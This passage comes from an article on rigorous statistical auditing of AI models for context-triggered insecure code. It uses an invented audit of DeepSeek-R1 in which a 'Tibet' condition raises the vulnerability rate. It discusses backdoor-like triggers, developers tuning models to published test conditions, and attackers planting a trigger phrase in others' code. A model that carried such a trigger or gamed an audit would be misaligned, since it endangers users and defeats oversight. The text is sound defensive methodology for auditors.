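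Leaving conditions out of the report makes the threshold too low. If an auditor tests 120 conditions but reports only 20, an account of 400 would appear to be enough for a 5% family-wise error rate, but the actual rate could be as high as 120/400, or 30%. Omissions can also be innocent. CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek-R1 with models from many providers but, to save space, published results for only two Western models and a smaller version of R1. Publishing the other results in a supplementary file would have avoided this omission.

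The record should also include unfinished runs. Wang makes claims only about completed runs, which is sensible when the size of each run is fixed. In a sequential audit, however, the auditor decides when a run is complete and could leave runs with unfavorable results open indefinitely.

### When only auditors with findings publish

If 20 honest teams each audit a harmless model with a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will probably raise a false alarm, just as one team probably would if it tried 20 seeds. If the teams that find nothing don't publish, the public sees only the false alarms, each with a valid test and a complete record.

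Suppose that teams audit 100 models, 10 of which write less secure code in some context. Each audit has an 80% chance of detecting the problem if it exists and a 5% chance of reporting it if it doesn't. On average, the audits will produce 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones. If the teams publish only these findings, about 36% of the published audits will be wrong, even though every team followed the rules.

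A reader who knows that 20 audits took place can make a rough correction by dividing a published e-value by 20, even if the other 19 remain secret, because an average of valid e-values is itself valid. In the invented audit, condition 17 eventually reaches an account of 3,626. Dividing by the 120 conditions gives about 30 against the global null, and dividing again by the 20 audits gives about 1.5, which is almost no evidence.

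Evidence from a fresh confirmation sample survives correction much better. Suppose 221 of 850 new answers under condition 17 are vulnerable. If the auditor fixed the bet at 0.43 beforehand, a new account for these draws alone reaches about 2,150. The auditor had already chosen the condition, so there is no need to divide by 120, and dividing by 20 still leaves about 108. The remaining weakness is that one team in 20 could easily have had a baseline that was low by chance, which a new baseline sample would fix.

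This correction is possible only if a registry lists every audit when it begins, including those that never report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the experiments and draft reports of results before preparing to test the model. Drafting the report in advance, with blanks for the numbers, would also make it harder to leave out an awkward result.

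A registry that accepts sealed plans has to publish how many plans each auditor deposits. Otherwise, even a genuine time stamp would prove very little, because an auditor could seal 100 plans, each predicting an effect for a different phrase, and open only the one whose prediction came true.

### Openness and the test set

Publishing the whole record also gives the developer the test set. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends transparency by default but advises evaluators to hold back some test data, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Publishers sometimes add canary strings, distinctive text that helps detect such copying but doesn't prevent it. The department also points out that developers can generate new training examples from a released test set, so withholding a small part may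 not be enough. How much to withhold is still debated.

Publishing the conditions of an audit can't change its result if the model is fixed and already released. It can make the next audit less reliable, because the developer can prepare a new version for those conditions.

Time-stamped hashes let the auditor commit to a list without revealing it. The auditor should hash each condition separately, so they can later reveal one without the rest. They also need to add a long random string to each phrase before hashing it. Without that string, a developer could hash thousands of likely phrases, such as "based in Tibet", and look for matches.

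Delayed release can happen in stages. At the start, the auditor publishes the hashes, the method and the code. With the result, they publish the flagged conditions with all their draws, and the number of draws and final account for every other condition. The auditor can publish the wording of those other conditions after replacing them in the next test. Until then, outsiders can check the arithmetic and the number of conditions, but not whether a sealed phrase was sensible or whether the auditor graded its answers correctly.

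A trusted third party could check the sealed part sooner. ISED Canada suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for developers, who may need the details to fix a flaw. NIST has begun to run tests on data that developers don't see, though its program will initially cover image analysis rather than code (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

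Keeping some conditions sealed also gives the next audit a comparison. If a new version of the model has improved on the published conditions but not on similar sealed ones, the developer may have trained it on the published list. This comparison works only if some of the sealed conditions have a real effect, so it would not be possible with one finding among 120. In that case, the auditor could write several new variants of the flagged phrase and keep those secret.

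Secrecy is harder to justify when users are already at risk. If a phrase in a license header makes a widely used model write exploitable code, clients need to know which phrase to remove. But an attacker who learns the phrase could add it to other people's projects. If the backdoor is strong, it makes sense to warn the developer and major users privately first and set a fixed date for publication. DeepSeek could release a corrected version, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

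### A model report for the running example

ISED Canada asks evaluators to state the purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and possible conflicts of interest. A report on the invented audit could cover these, along with the stopping rule, in one long paragraph:

> We tested whether any of 120 conditions raises the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code, averaged over 50 fixed tasks. We deposited the conditions, tasks, grading instructions and code on 2 March and took the random seed from a public dice roll on 3 March. At baseline, 950 of 5,000 answers (19.0%) were vulnerable, with a one-sided 99% upper limit of 20.3%. We tested every condition against that limit with a fixed bet of 0.43, sampling the remaining conditions in rotation. We dropped a condition when its account fell to 1/5 and flagged it when its account reached 3,000. The flagging threshold keeps the chance of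 any false alarm, including one caused by an unlucky baseline, to at most 5%. The search ended after 11,377 draws, with one condition flagged and 119 dropped. The flagged condition was an industrial control system based in Tibet, whose account reached 3,626 after 540 draws. In a separate sample of 850 draws, whose size we fixed beforehand, 221 answers (26.0%) were vulnerable, 7.0 points above baseline (95% interval 3.9 to 10.1). Any condition with a true rate of 27.3% or more had at most a 20% chance of being dropped, so we can't rule out smaller effects among the dropped conditions, or occasional ones of this size. We counted refusals as not vulnerable and list their rate for every condition. A language model graded the answers. In a human check, it had wrongly marked 8 of 140 secure answers as vulnerable under the Tibet condition and 7 of 140 at baseline. We added no conditions, restarted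 no accounts and changed no grades. These results apply to our 50 tasks and to the model files and settings listed in the record. Our employer sells software that scans code for vulnerabilities. We have published every draw for the baseline and the Tibet condition, and the number of draws and final account for the rest. An independent institute holds the remaining records, which we will release on 1 March next year.
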